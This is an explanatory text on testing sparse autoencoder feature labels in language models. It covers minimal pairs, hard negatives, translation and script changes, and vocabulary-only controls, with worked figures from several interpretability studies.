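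Length doesn't need its own row if both texts in a pair have the same number of tokens. Position can matter too, because a token's vector depends on what precedes it. In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) pair two sentence openings only if every word boundary falls at the same token position in both and all tokens after the subject are identical.

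### Strings inside other words

Some cues are shorter than a word. In the benchmark's task on cats, Claude Opus 5 compared candidate features on the texts below. Tan and colleagues print these texts as excerpts. A dash marks an activation they do not report.

| Text | 19127 | 62610 (reference) | 2662 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My cat sleeps on the windowsill" | 32.92 | 30.96 | 19.88 |
| "Copycat killer" | 44.00 | 1.27 | – |
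| "Catalytic converter" | 24.54 | 0.00 | – |
| Twitching whiskers, pouncing on a laser dot | – | 27.17 | 43.83 |
| A soft purr, tortoiseshell markings | – | 45.92 | 5.49 |

On the cat sentence alone, feature 19127 looks slightly better than the reference. But it is even more active on "Copycat killer", which contains the string "cat" but doesn't mention an animal, so Opus 5 rejected it. The reference feature hardly responds to either distractor, but it does fire on the last two excerpts, which describe a cat without using the word. Feature 2662 is much more active on whiskers and pouncing than on purring, so its label would have to be narrower than "cat".

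Tan and colleagues conclude that feature 19127 detects the substring "cat". The distractors show that the feature can be active on text that isn't about a cat, but they don't show that it needs the substring. In the Portuguese task, the feature was also strongly active on the passage about a visit to a market, so it may be strongly active on most texts. A sentence without the substring, such as one about a dog on a windowsill, would have tested this.

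String distractors are also harder to interpret because the model receives tokens, not letters. If the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, keeps "catalytic" whole, the model never receives "cat" as a separate token. The tester should check the split before treating a feature's failure to activate as evidence.

### Minimal pairs for linguistic properties

Grammatical properties allow more closely matched pairs, because changing one word or ending can remove the property. In *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs for 18 linguistic properties and tested them on SAEs for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. For each property, they collected 80 Chinese and English sentences that have it. They wrote the first few by hand, had a language model generate the rest, and reviewed them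 all.

Most properties have two sets of controls, minimal pairs and counterfactual sentences. For the minimal pairs, Jing and colleagues edited only the part of the sentence that carries the property, even if the result was ungrammatical. The counterfactual sentences lack the property but are grammatical.

| Property | Original | Minimal pair | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | "The books on the shelf are …" | "The book on the shelf are …" | "The book on the shelf is …" |
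| Genitive | "The color of the sky changed at sunset." | "The color the sky changed at sunset." | "He ran out of time." |
| Contrast | "She was very tired, yet she kept working." | "She was very tired, she kept working." | "She was very tired, then she took a short nap." |

In the plural example, the minimal pair changes only one word but introduces a grammatical error. The counterfactual also changes the verb, which removes the error. In the genitive example, deleting "of" removes both the genitive and the word that signals it. "He ran out of time" keeps "of" without the genitive, but it has almost nothing else in common with the original sentence.

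The contrast example is weaker. Both controls lack "yet", so a feature that responds only to words like "but" and "yet" would pass. The minimal pair also arguably still expresses a contrast, since people who are very tired usually stop working. A feature that responds to the meaning might fire there, and the score would count this as an error. A better control would use "yet" without a contrast, as in "She has not finished yet."

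To score a feature, let $p_1$ be the share of sentences with the property on which it fires, and $p_0$ the share of controls on which it fires. Jing and colleagues calculate a probability of necessity (PN), a probability of sufficiency (PS), and their harmonic mean, which they call Feature Representation Confidence (FRC):

$$\mathrm{PN} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}, \qquad \mathrm{PS} = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}, \qquad \mathrm{FRC} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{PN}\,\mathrm{PS}}{\mathrm{PN} + \mathrm{PS}}$$

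PN is low if the feature often fires without the property, and PS is low if it often stays silent when the property is present. They calculate FRC for each set of controls and average the two. Substituting the first two formulas into the third gives a simpler form (author's calculation):

$$\mathrm{FRC} = \frac{2(p_1 - p_0)}{1 + (p_1 - p_0)}$$

FRC therefore depends only on the difference between the two shares. The contrast feature has a PN of 100%, a PS of 87.5% and an FRC of 93.3%, so it fires on 87.5% of the contrasts and none of the controls. A feature that fired on every contrast and 12.5% of the controls would have the same FRC, although its errors would be firing on controls rather than missing contrasts.

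Eight of the 18 properties have a feature with an FRC of 100%, and nine more have one between 92.2% and 99.4%. Metaphor is lowest at 81.6%.

These scores are probably higher than a fresh test would give, for two reasons. Jing and colleagues selected features that fired on the original sentences and hardly at all on the controls, then scored them on the same sentences. They also ignored activations on controls below one fifth of the feature's maximum. Their simile feature reaches 3.288 on "like" in "Her eyes sparkled like stars in the night sky" and 0.557 on "like" in "He looks like his father." The feature therefore fires on the second sentence, a good hard negative, but the scoring counts it as silent there. This cutoff is acceptable for showing that the feature fires strongly on similes, but not that it fires only on them.

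### Varying form and topic separately

A set of texts can also vary wording and subject independently. In *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an independent researcher tested 688 texts on two models, GPT-2 Small and the much larger Gemma 2 9B. The texts form 241 sets in seven categories, including mathematics, Python code and social media. Most sets express the same content in three forms, such as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight".

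For each combination of topic and form, the researcher picked five "specialist" features, which fire on many of its texts and on few texts about other topics. To test whether two forms of one topic have the same specialists, the researcher measured the Jaccard similarity of their lists, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists that share one feature score 1/9, or about 0.11, and two that share two features score 2/8, or 0.25.

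The average overlap was 0.151 for GPT-2 Small and 0.181 for Gemma. Of 19 comparisons between forms, six in GPT-2 Small and seven in Gemma had no specialist in common. The researcher concludes that specialists respond to surface form, not meaning. This conclusion fits most specialists, but two unrelated lists drawn from thousands of features would almost never overlap, so an overlap of one or two features in five suggests that a minority respond to a topic in more than one form.

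The activations of all features taken together gave a different result when the researcher compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of activations are proportional. According to the post's summary, texts on the same topic in different forms had an average similarity of 0.503 in GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.137 for texts on different topics. The figures for Gemma were 0.825 and 0.695. The post gives somewhat higher values elsewhere, but the gap is similar.

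Texts on different topics usually differ in form too, so these figures show that topic matters but not that it matters more than form. A second measure, the silhouette score, compares the two directly. It runs from −1 to 1 and rises when texts in the same group are close together and far from other groups. Grouping by topic scored higher than grouping by form, but only by 0.042 in GPT-2 Small and 0.080 in Gemma.

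The researcher has moderate confidence in the method and in its application to other models. The work is a small-scale exploration, and the researcher does not claim new findings. The texts in the non-English category are only approximate translations of one another. Anyone who finds a feature with "8-3" should also test it on "Eight minus three" before calling it a feature for subtraction.

### The sentence around the word

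If the positives appear in one sentence frame and the controls in another, a feature can respond to the frame instead of the terms. Another independent researcher tested this in Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, by comparing the features active on ten abstract terms, such as "censorship", with those active on ten concrete ones, such as "limestone". In the original prompts, the abstract terms followed a phrase about the nuances of a debate, and the concrete terms followed a phrase about components. The two groups shared few active features, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.059. When both groups used the same frame, as in "Tell me about limestone", the similarity rose to between 0.17 and 0.24 across four frames. The original frames had therefore exaggerated the separation between the groups, but they hadn't created all of it.

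The researcher then looked for features whose average activation was at least twice as high for one group as for the other in four or more of the five frames. There were 57 such "robust" features for concrete terms and 18 for abstract ones. About 30% of those for concrete terms seemed coincidental. One was labelled "the letter m", and several of the concrete words contain an m.

Removing this coincidence would have required new words, not just new frames, because every frame used the same ten words. The 30% figure is also uncertain, because it comes from reading the features' published labels, which are hypotheses too.

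### Hard negatives and neutral controls

A hard negative tests one rival description of the feature, such as "the word 'sorry'" or "deliveries". A neutral control tests whether the feature fires on text in general. A set needs both. For example, feature 19127 looked like a string detector on the hard negatives, and only the market passage, a neutral control, cast doubt on that.

AxBench, the earlier benchmark of 500 concepts, includes contrast texts based on words with more than one meaning. A language model lists words related to the concept, keeps those with a second, unrelated meaning, and writes texts that use the second meaning. For apologies, it could write a text about a parcel "in a sorry condition". The procedure is easy to automate, but it covers only cues that are words. It would not produce a message that reports a late delivery without apologising.

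The choice of hard negatives can decide which feature looks better. In the task on real estate listings, the agent Grok 4.6 rejected feature 84434 because it fired on advertisements for things other than housing, and submitted feature 17219 instead. On the benchmark's own texts, the rejected feature had an AUROC of 1.000 and the submitted one 0.917. Both results can be correct. A feature for advertisements would fail a control that uses car advertisements, because they keep the format of a listing and change only the topic. It would pass a control that uses articles about mortgages, because they keep the topic but aren't advertisements.

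### New words for the final test

Text written for the final test can repeat the vocabulary that helped to select the feature. If a tester uses apologies about parcels and invoices to find a feature, a second batch of apologies about parcels and invoices will not show whether the feature depends on those words.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this by splitting their material by word. They study how interventions on SAE features affect a model's choice between "is" and "are" after openings such as "The nurse near the drivers" (an invented example). The second noun is called an attractor because the verb may agree with it instead of the subject. In each matched pair, only the subject changes between singular and plural. Across pairs, singular and plural subjects occur with both singular and plural attractors, so the number of the nearest noun can't serve as a proxy for the subject's number.

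The researchers divided 280 nouns into 70 blocks of four, each with two subjects and two attractors, and used no noun in more than one block or role. They reserved eight blocks for planning. The six features they tested came from an earlier search on 45 pairs, which they kept separate from the later evaluation on new words.

The 32 pairs in each block are not 32 independent tests, because they all come from the same four nouns and an unusual noun would influence many of them at once. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate uncertainty by block where they can. They acknowledge that even blocks may not be independent, because all the sentences share a template. A cue in either the frame or the words remains when only the other is changed.

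Strict matching also reduces the sample. Of 1,984 pairs from the other 62 blocks, 337 passed the first checks, which required aligned tokens, correct answers from the unmodified model and an accurate SAE reconstruction. After further checks, 252 remained. The results apply to sentences that this model already handles well.

### Imperfect pairs

No two texts differ in only one thing. Removing an apology also changes the tone of a message and what is likely to come next, and Jing and colleagues' plural pairs differ either in grammaticality or in a second word. This is a serious objection to any single pair. For pair $j$, write $A_j^{+}$ for the activation on the text with the property and $A_j^{-}$ for the activation on its partner:

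$$A_j^{+} - A_j^{-} = \tau + r_j$$

Here $\tau$ is the effect of the property, which for simplicity is the same in every pair, and $r_j$ is the effect of everything else that differs. One pair gives one number, which cannot be divided between the two. Averaging over $n$ pairs gives

$$\tau + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

Adding pairs shrinks the second term if the leftover differences favour the positive text in some pairs and the control in others, but not if every pair has the same flaw. Eighty controls with the same kind of grammatical error reduce it no more than one does, which is why the grammatical counterfactuals are useful. A feature that passes both sets is unlikely to depend on grammatical errors alone.

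Suppose a feature does not respond to the property, and any other differences between the paired texts are equally likely to favour either one. The positive text then has a 1 in 2 chance of scoring higher in a single pair, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance of scoring higher in all of ten independent pairs (author's calculation). If the apologies are always longer than their controls, a feature whose activation rises with length could score the apology higher in every pair, so the tester should make some apologies longer than their controls and others shorter. The report should also give the share of pairs in which the positive text scores higher, because AUROC compares every positive with every control and ignores the pairing.

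The positives need as much variety as the controls. In the benchmark's task on tax filing, the reference feature reaches 32.83 on a text about itemised deductions but only 0.90 on one about Form 4868, a request for more time to file. A competing feature scores almost the same on both, at 46.92 and 46.75. If all the positives had been about deductions, the test would have missed this gap in the reference feature. Translation adds a different kind of variety because it changes nearly every word but keeps the content.

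## What does changing the language show?

A feature should still fire on a translated sentence if its label names a meaning, but not if its label names the original language. A feature that fires on "Sorry for the delay" and on its French translation may respond to apologies, but it does not respond only to English. If it fires only on the English sentence, the label could be "English" or "apologies in English". Testing the feature on an English sentence that is not an apology would distinguish the two.

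### One sentence in four forms

Karne used Serbian to separate meaning from script. Serbs write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and fixed rules convert one spelling into the other without loss. For example, "Hvala" and "Хвала" are the same word (thank you).

Karne took 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of English sentences with professional translations. They come in roughly equal parts from news, educational texts and travel guides. Each sentence appears in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. For each version, Karne added a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, making 3,600 texts in all.

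Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the English paraphrases and translated them into Russian and Serbian. Two native speakers of each language then judged whether the paraphrases kept the meaning and sounded natural, and corrected those that did not. They accepted 96.0% of the English paraphrases, 90.7% of the Russian and 70.7% of the Serbian without changes. The median correction changed one to three words.

Karne ran the texts through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which of 16,384 SAE features fired on the last token at each of the model's 62 layers. If $F(s)$ is the set of features that fire on text $s$, the Jaccard similarity of two texts, also called the Jaccard index, is

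$$J(s, s') = \frac{|F(s) \cap F(s')|}{|F(s) \cup F(s')|}$$

At layer 31, a text had about 22 active features on average. Two texts with 22 active features each and 11 in common would have an index of 11/33, or 0.33.

The table gives the averages over all layers. The last column is the author's calculation.

| What differs | Texts compared | Jaccard index | Features in common, if each text has 22 |
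|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 | 19 |
| Wording | English sentence and its English paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 15 |
| Script, language and wording | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 |
| Script, language, wording and meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 5 |

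An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share little besides their content, yet their features overlap three times as much as those of unrelated texts. The overlap index reaches 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Some features therefore respond to something that stays the same when the script, language and wording change.

The overlap between the two languages could come from the topic alone. The unrelated sentence differs in topic as well as in what it says, so a general feature for sport would raise the overlap between two versions of a sentence about a skier just as a more precise feature would. A Russian sentence about a different skier would be a stricter control. The overlap was also measured between two Slavic languages with many similar words, and would probably be lower for Serbian and Turkish.

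### Testing labels in Serbian

Two sets of features can overlap heavily even if individual labels are wrong, so Karne also looked at individual features on individual sentences. Each case paired a feature with a sentence for which the feature fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. Karne took the feature labels from Neuronpedia and had a Claude model discard those that named a script, a language or particular words instead of content. At layer 53, this left 1,392 cases from 555 features.

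To count how often such labels fail, let $P$ be the set of cases, each a feature $i$ and a sentence $s$, and let $s_c$ be version $c$ of that sentence. The miss rate is the share of cases in which the feature stays silent on that version:

$$\mathrm{MR}(c) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(i,s) \in P} \mathbf{1}\left[\, i \notin F(s_c) \,\right]$$

The bracketed term counts 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
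|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the average miss rate for Serbian is 30.1%, about four times the rate within English (7.3%) and about twice the rate within Russian (15.4%). Karne describes it as about four times the rate within a language, which is true for English but not for Russian.

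Both comparisons probably exaggerate the problem with Serbian. Karne selected features that fired on the English original and the Russian paraphrase, and the test texts in those languages are rewordings of the same two sentences. Karne used no Serbian text in the selection, so some of the gap would appear even if the features handled all three languages equally well, and Karne treats the gap as an upper bound. Selecting the features on English alone would allow a fairer comparison of Russian and Serbian.

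Comparing the two Serbian scripts avoids this problem. The texts contain the same words in the same order, and neither script was used to select the features. At layer 16, the miss rates are nearly equal. At layer 53, the Cyrillic rate is 1.35 times the Latin rate (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). At the deepest layer tested, the ratio is similar in Gemma-3-12B, at 1.33. In the 1B model it is 1.18, and the confidence interval has a lower bound of 1.00.

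One of the features behind these figures, labeled "musical instruments", fired on the English, Russian and Serbian Latin versions of a sentence about how to move a bow, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. Someone who relied on the label would not know that the script mattered.

However, some misses are not failures to detect the labelled concept. Karne checked 60 misses by hand and found the concept at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. The other sentences lacked the concept, so the feature was consistent with its label when it didn't fire in Serbian, and inconsistent when it fired in English and Russian. The check can't be used to correct the miss rates because it didn't cover sentences on which the features fired.

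Karne repeated the test with labels written by a different model and found almost the same ratio at layer 53, 1.36. The labels only determine which cases enter the test, and the ratios are also similar without that filter. The agreement therefore shows that the script gap does not depend on which model wrote the labels, but it is not independent evidence that the labels are accurate.

### What silence means

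Because Karne reads only the last token, a feature that fires earlier in the sentence but not at its end counts as inactive. Word order differs between languages, so the word that activates a feature may come near the end in English and near the beginning in Serbian. Word order can't explain the gap between the two Serbian scripts, because it is the same in both.

A miss may also mean that the feature responded too weakly to pass its threshold. The SAEs use JumpReLU, and at layer 31 the median active feature is at 1.67 times its threshold, so a drop of about 40% would reduce its output to zero (author's calculation). The miss rate doesn't distinguish a weaker response from no response, but comparing the values before the threshold is applied would.

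Karne suggests that a more general feature could fire in place of the inactive one when the model is less certain about a text, but did not examine which features fired. Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn that an inactive feature does not mean that the information is absent. The misses are therefore evidence against the labels, but they do not show that the model fails to understand Serbian.

Karne suspects that the features are less reliable on forms the model saw less often in training. English accounts for 40–45% of web pages in a large public crawl, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%. About 70% of Serbian usage is in Latin script, according to a 2016 estimate. The miss rates rise as these shares fall. But the figures describe general usage, not Gemma's training data, and the comparison covers only four forms. The selection also favoured English and Russian. A stronger test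 would include languages for which the explanations predict different results, such as a common language unrelated to English or Russian and a rare one closely related to either.

### Grammar across languages

A grammatical property can survive translation only if the other language has it too. A feature for plural nouns should fire on the French translation of "the books", but a feature for grammatical gender has nothing to respond to in Turkish, which has no grammatical gender.

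In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for shared grammatical features in 23 languages. They trained a separate classifier for each grammatical property in each language, using vectors from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and of Aya-23-8B, a model built for those 23 languages. They then estimated how much each SAE feature influenced each classifier's output and kept the 32 most influential.

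The lists of the 32 most influential features for the same grammatical property overlapped by up to 50% across languages. Between two languages, that would mean about 21 of 32 features in common (author's calculation). One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages studied that have grammatical gender. Lists for different properties overlapped by 13.9% on average, so features that matter for grammar in general don't explain most of the overlap between languages.

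Brinkmann and colleagues also tested the classifiers after removing features. Removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages reduced the average performance for Llama to 61%. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%, so a small group of features accounted for most of the drop in many languages at once.

The study shows that one feature can matter for a grammatical property in many languages, which a surface cue such as the English plural "-s" could not easily explain. However, it measures the feature's influence on a classifier, and a classifier can use anything that tends to accompany the property. A particular feature labelled "plural" would still need its own test in each language.

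### Finding features for a language

When the label names a language, the translations are the controls. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same 100 sentences in ten languages. If $\mu_i^L$ is the mean activation of feature $i$ on the tokens of language $L$, and $K$ is the number of languages, their measure of monolinguality is

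$$\nu_i^L = \mu_i^L - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{L' \neq L} \mu_i^{L'}$$

One feature at layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B has a mean activation of 16.51 on Chinese, 4.69 on Japanese, 2.49 on Korean and 1.98 on Thai. The mean is below 1 on Vietnamese and Arabic, and the feature is inactive on English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The average over the nine languages other than Chinese is 1.10. Subtracting this from the Chinese mean gives the feature a monolinguality of 15.4 for Chinese (author's calculation).

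Averaging over the other languages can hide a strong response to a related one. Suppose one feature has a mean of 40 on Spanish, 30 on Portuguese and zero on the other eight languages, while another has a mean of 20 on Spanish and zero on everything else. The first has a monolinguality of 36.7 for Spanish and the second only 20, although only the second is specific to Spanish. The problem also occurs in practice. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the feature with the second-highest score for French is also one of the top two for Spanish.

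Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, measure how often a feature fires instead of how strongly. For each of 15 languages $k$, they calculate the share $p_i^k$ of tokens on which feature $i$ fires. They divide these shares by their sum to get $q_i^k$, and calculate the entropy

$$H_i = -\sum_{k} q_i^k \ln q_i^k$$

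The entropy is 0 if the feature fires in only one language and $\ln 15$, about 2.71, if it fires equally often in all 15.

A feature can have low entropy and still be shared by two related languages. A feature that fires on 40% of Portuguese tokens, 30% of Spanish tokens and nothing else has an entropy of 0.68. One that fires on 40% of Portuguese tokens and 2% of the tokens in each of the 14 other languages is more specific to Portuguese, but has a higher entropy of 1.76 (author's calculation).

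Andrylie and colleagues therefore reject a feature if it fires in any second language at least half as often as in its main one. The invented feature for Portuguese and Spanish would fail this rule, because 30% is more than half of 40%. They also require that, in at least one language, a feature fires on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the texts, which excludes features for single words or topics. Of about two million features in all layers of Llama 3.2 1B, 540 passed. Counting how often these features fired identified the language of new texts about as well as fastText, a standard tool for the task.

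Auto-interpretation can miss that a feature is specific to one language. A language model labelled two features that this method had selected as specific to English. One label described conversational and narrative fragments and the other described the structural elements of formal writing, but neither mentioned English. If nearly all the texts that activate a feature are in English, the label may omit the language because it doesn't distinguish one text from another. Translating the texts would reveal that the feature depends on English.

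Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, use a simpler comparison. For each of four languages, they run 1,000 sentences and their English translations through Gemma 2 and select the features whose average activation differs most between the two languages. Changing the activation of one such feature switches the model's output to the target language in up to 90% of cases.

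The parallel sentences keep the topic constant, but English is the only control language. A feature that responds to Romance languages in general, or to anything that isn't English, could rank highest for Spanish. Successful steering does not rule out either possibility.

Evidence from activations and interventions can also conflict. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) studied translation in Gemma-3-4B and two other models. In the later layers, SAE features clearly distinguished related target languages, but changing the model's vector at the last token in those layers did not change which of those languages it wrote.

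### Words from one language in a sentence from another

A feature for Spanish might respond to individual Spanish words or to a passage in Spanish. Deng and colleagues used code-switching, the mixing of languages within a text, to distinguish these possibilities. They had GPT-4o write five short sentences per language, each ending in a noun, and replaced the noun with its equivalent in other languages. They then measured how strongly the language features activated on the noun, with and without the rest of the sentence.

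The Spanish feature was only weakly active on French and Korean nouns presented alone. It became more active when the same nouns came at the end of a Spanish sentence, but less so than on Spanish nouns in that position. The French and Korean features became less active on nouns from their own languages when those nouns ended a Spanish sentence. Both effects were larger in deeper layers.

The noun is the same in both conditions, so the preceding Spanish text must account for the increase. The Spanish feature therefore does not respond only to Spanish words. This counts against the label "Spanish" if the label means Spanish words, but for it if the label means Spanish text, which can include a Korean noun.

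The Spanish context changed the features more on French nouns than on Korean ones. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because Spanish and French are similar. There were only five sentences per language, so the result could also depend on the particular nouns.

### Why a close relative is a harder control

English differs from Portuguese in vocabulary, accents, word endings and grammar. A feature that responds to any of these may not activate on English, so English controls cannot show which one the feature responds to. A control language that shares more with Portuguese leaves fewer possible explanations. The table shows how four hypothetical features would respond to translations of a Portuguese text.

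| What the feature responds to | English | Spanish | Galician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any language other than English | silent | fires | fires |
| Common Romance words such as "de" and "que" | silent | fires | fires |
| Words that Portuguese shares with Galician but not Spanish, such as "quente" (hot) | silent | silent | fires |
| Portuguese | silent | silent | silent |

All four features pass the test with English. Spanish rules out two of them, and only Galician rules out the third. This is why the Galician translation in Tan and colleagues' Portuguese task was informative even though neither leading candidate activated on Spanish.

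A closely related language can also be too similar for the test. "O café está quente" (The coffee is hot) is a correct sentence in both Portuguese and Galician, so no feature could distinguish the two languages from that sentence alone. The tester needs texts in which the languages differ, for example in the word for "not", which is "não" in Portuguese and "non" in Galician.

If a Portuguese feature also fires on Galician, the cause may be shared spelling, or the model may have seen little Galician and process it as unusual Portuguese. In the second case, the feature would reflect the model's own classification. In either case, "Portuguese and Galician" describes the feature better than "Portuguese". The languages in the test set limit what a tester can discover. Deng and colleagues used ten languages, including Spanish and French but not Galician, so a feature could have high monolinguality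 for Portuguese and still fire on Galician.

### Language or script?

Many languages have a script that few or no others use, so a feature that seems specific to a language may respond to its script instead. To tell which, the tester needs text in the same language but a different script, or in a different language that uses the same script. For a feature labelled "Hindi", the tester could use Hindi written in Latin letters and Marathi, which shares Hindi's Devanagari script.

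In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) romanised FLORES+ sentences from many non-Latin scripts, converting them into Latin letters. They used the entropy method to select language-specific features separately for the original and romanised texts. The overlap between the two sets, measured by the Jaccard index, was typically below 0.3. The features for romanised text also had close to zero overlap with those for English, so the model was not simply treating romanised text as English.

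Shuffling the words of each sentence, which keeps the script, changed the selection much less. The overlap often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese, but was lower for several languages that use Latin letters.

The low overlap after romanisation appears at first to contradict Karne's finding that the two Serbian scripts share most of their features. The first two rows below come from Karne's study and the third from Verma and colleagues.

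| Change of script | Model | Features compared | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbian, Cyrillic to Latin | Gemma-3-27B | All features active on a sentence's last token | 0.73 |
| Serbian, Cyrillic to Latin | Llama-3.1-8B | All features active on a sentence's last token | 0.48 |
| Several non-Latin scripts to Latin | Llama-3.2-1B | Features selected as specific to a language | Typically below 0.3 |

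The most important difference is which features are compared. The features active on a Serbian sentence include some for its topic, grammar and punctuation, and there is little reason to expect these to depend on the alphabet. Verma and colleagues compare only features that fire much more in one language than in others, and script is one of the easiest ways to tell languages apart. So most of the features active on a sentence could stay active when the script changes, even if most of the language-specific ones do not.

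Serbs read and write both of their alphabets, but text romanised by a program is rare in a model's training data. Karne points out that romanisation therefore changes how natural the text is as well as its script. Romanisation can also lose information, because several characters of the original script may become the same Latin letters (*One Script Instead of Hundreds?*, 2026). In Chinese, for example, "mā" (mother) and "mǎ" (horse) both become "ma" without their tone marks. This loss need not be serious, because models trained on romanised text performed only slightly worse than those trained on the original scripts.

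Verma and colleagues considered whether the models failed to understand romanised text. Larger models translated it fairly well, yet their features for the two scripts still overlapped little, so lack of understanding does not fully explain the low overlap. Applying the entropy method to Serbian in both alphabets would show how much of the remaining difference comes from unnatural text.

The two studies suggest that a feature should be tested in a second script whether its label names a language or content. A feature whose label names a language may depend on the first script. The risk seems lower for content labels, though, since Karne's miss rates suggest that these features will usually still activate after a change of script.

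### What else a translation changes

A translation usually changes the number of tokens. Karne's sentences average 26 tokens in English, 36 in Russian, 40 in Serbian Latin and 45 in Serbian Cyrillic, although all have about 20 words. The extra tokens favour the longer versions if the tester scores a text by its highest activations. Reading only the last token avoids this advantage, but not the effects of splitting words into smaller pieces. Cutting the longer versions to the same number of tokens would remove part of their content.

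Karne tested whether the difference in token count explained the differences between the Serbian scripts. Over the 300 sentences, the token-count difference accounted for only about 3% of the variation in overlap, as measured by the Jaccard index. The test did not cover miss rates, so tokenisation could still contribute to the higher miss rate for Cyrillic.

Translations may also sound less natural than the originals. The validators corrected 88 of the 300 Serbian paraphrases and 12 of the English ones, and most of the Serbian corrections concerned meaning. The features missed the corrected Serbian paraphrases about three percentage points more often than the uncorrected ones, a difference that may be due to chance. Since the validators corrected the faults before the test, the quality of the paraphrases probably explains little of the gap between English and Serbian. A tester who has no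 native speakers to check the translations could easily mistake a bad translation for a bad label.

Names can skew the results of a language swap in either direction. "Kennedy" becomes "Кенеди" in Serbian Cyrillic and "Kenedi" in Serbian Latin, so a feature that depends on the English spelling could stop activating even in the Latin script. If a translator leaves the name unchanged, a feature that responds only to the name will stay active and seem to respond to the meaning. Some test texts should therefore contain no names. Karne found a higher miss rate for Cyrillic in every topic group, including science and technology, where names are less common.

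Topics differ between languages too. Portuguese texts mention Brazil more often than English texts do, so a tester who compared web pages in the two languages could mistake a Brazil feature for a Portuguese-language feature. Parallel sentences remove this difference. But the FLORES+ sentences were originally written in English, and the collection may miss subjects that speakers of other languages often write about.

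Finally, the SAE may have seen little of the language. The SAEs that Andrylie and colleagues used for Gemma 2 learned mainly from English text, as did those of Brinkmann and colleagues. An SAE can rebuild the model's vectors less accurately in a language it rarely saw, and whatever is missing from the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ cannot appear in any feature. Qian and Scherrer measure the accuracy as

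$$1 - \frac{\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction. They also found a signal that the features did not capture. In the middle layers of Gemma-3-4B, adding a single direction to the model's vector could switch the output to English, but no set of SAE features they tried reproduced the effect.

If a feature doesn't activate on text in another language, a tester should check that the model can translate the text and that the SAE reconstructs it about as well as the English version before concluding that the feature's label is wrong. Verma and colleagues checked that the model could translate the text, and Brinkmann and colleagues verified that their SAEs reconstructed other languages well. If a text fails either check, the feature may be inactive because of a problem with the model or the SAE as a whole, so the result is only weak evidence about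 the label.

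## What does a vocabulary-only control show?

A vocabulary-only control keeps the words typical of a property but removes the property itself. If a feature labelled "apologies" fires on "The garden was in a sorry state", the word "sorry" is sufficient to activate it, at least in that sentence. To find out whether the word is also necessary, the tester needs apologies without it, such as "I should have called you, and I ask your forgiveness."

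The right label depends on both results. If "sorry" is sufficient and necessary, the feature responds to the word. If it is neither, the feature may respond to apologies, or to some other cue. If it is only one of the two, the label has to mention both apologies and the word. (Jing and colleagues used the same two terms in their scores, but for the property rather than the words.)

To show that a feature doesn't need the typical vocabulary, a tester has to remove all of that vocabulary, not just one word. For example, "I ask your forgiveness" avoids "sorry" but contains "forgiveness", which is just as typical of apologies.

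### Separating the words from the property

The table shows six forms of the test, with invented examples. The first five test whether words are sufficient, and the last tests whether they are necessary.

| Form | Example | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | "sorry, apologise, forgive, fault" | No grammar, and more typical words per line than any real apology |
| Scrambled sentence | "late I sorry parcel am your that arrived" | Word order and grammar, though a reader can still guess the meaning |
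| Word mentioned, not used | "The word 'sorry' has five letters." | Adds quotation marks and the topic of language |
| Word in another sense | "The garden was in a sorry state." | Topic |
| Words inserted into other text | "The museum sorry opens forgive at nine." | Interrupts the sentence |
| Text without the typical words | "I broke your mug. That was careless of me, and I'll buy you a new one." | Often longer and less direct, with typical words of its own |

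Each form changes something besides the property, so each needs a baseline that makes the same extra change. For the word list, the baseline could be a list of words about gardening. A feature that fires equally on both lists may be responding to the list format. For the Portuguese word lists, the baseline would be a list of English words, and for inserted words, it would be the same number of neutral words in the same places.

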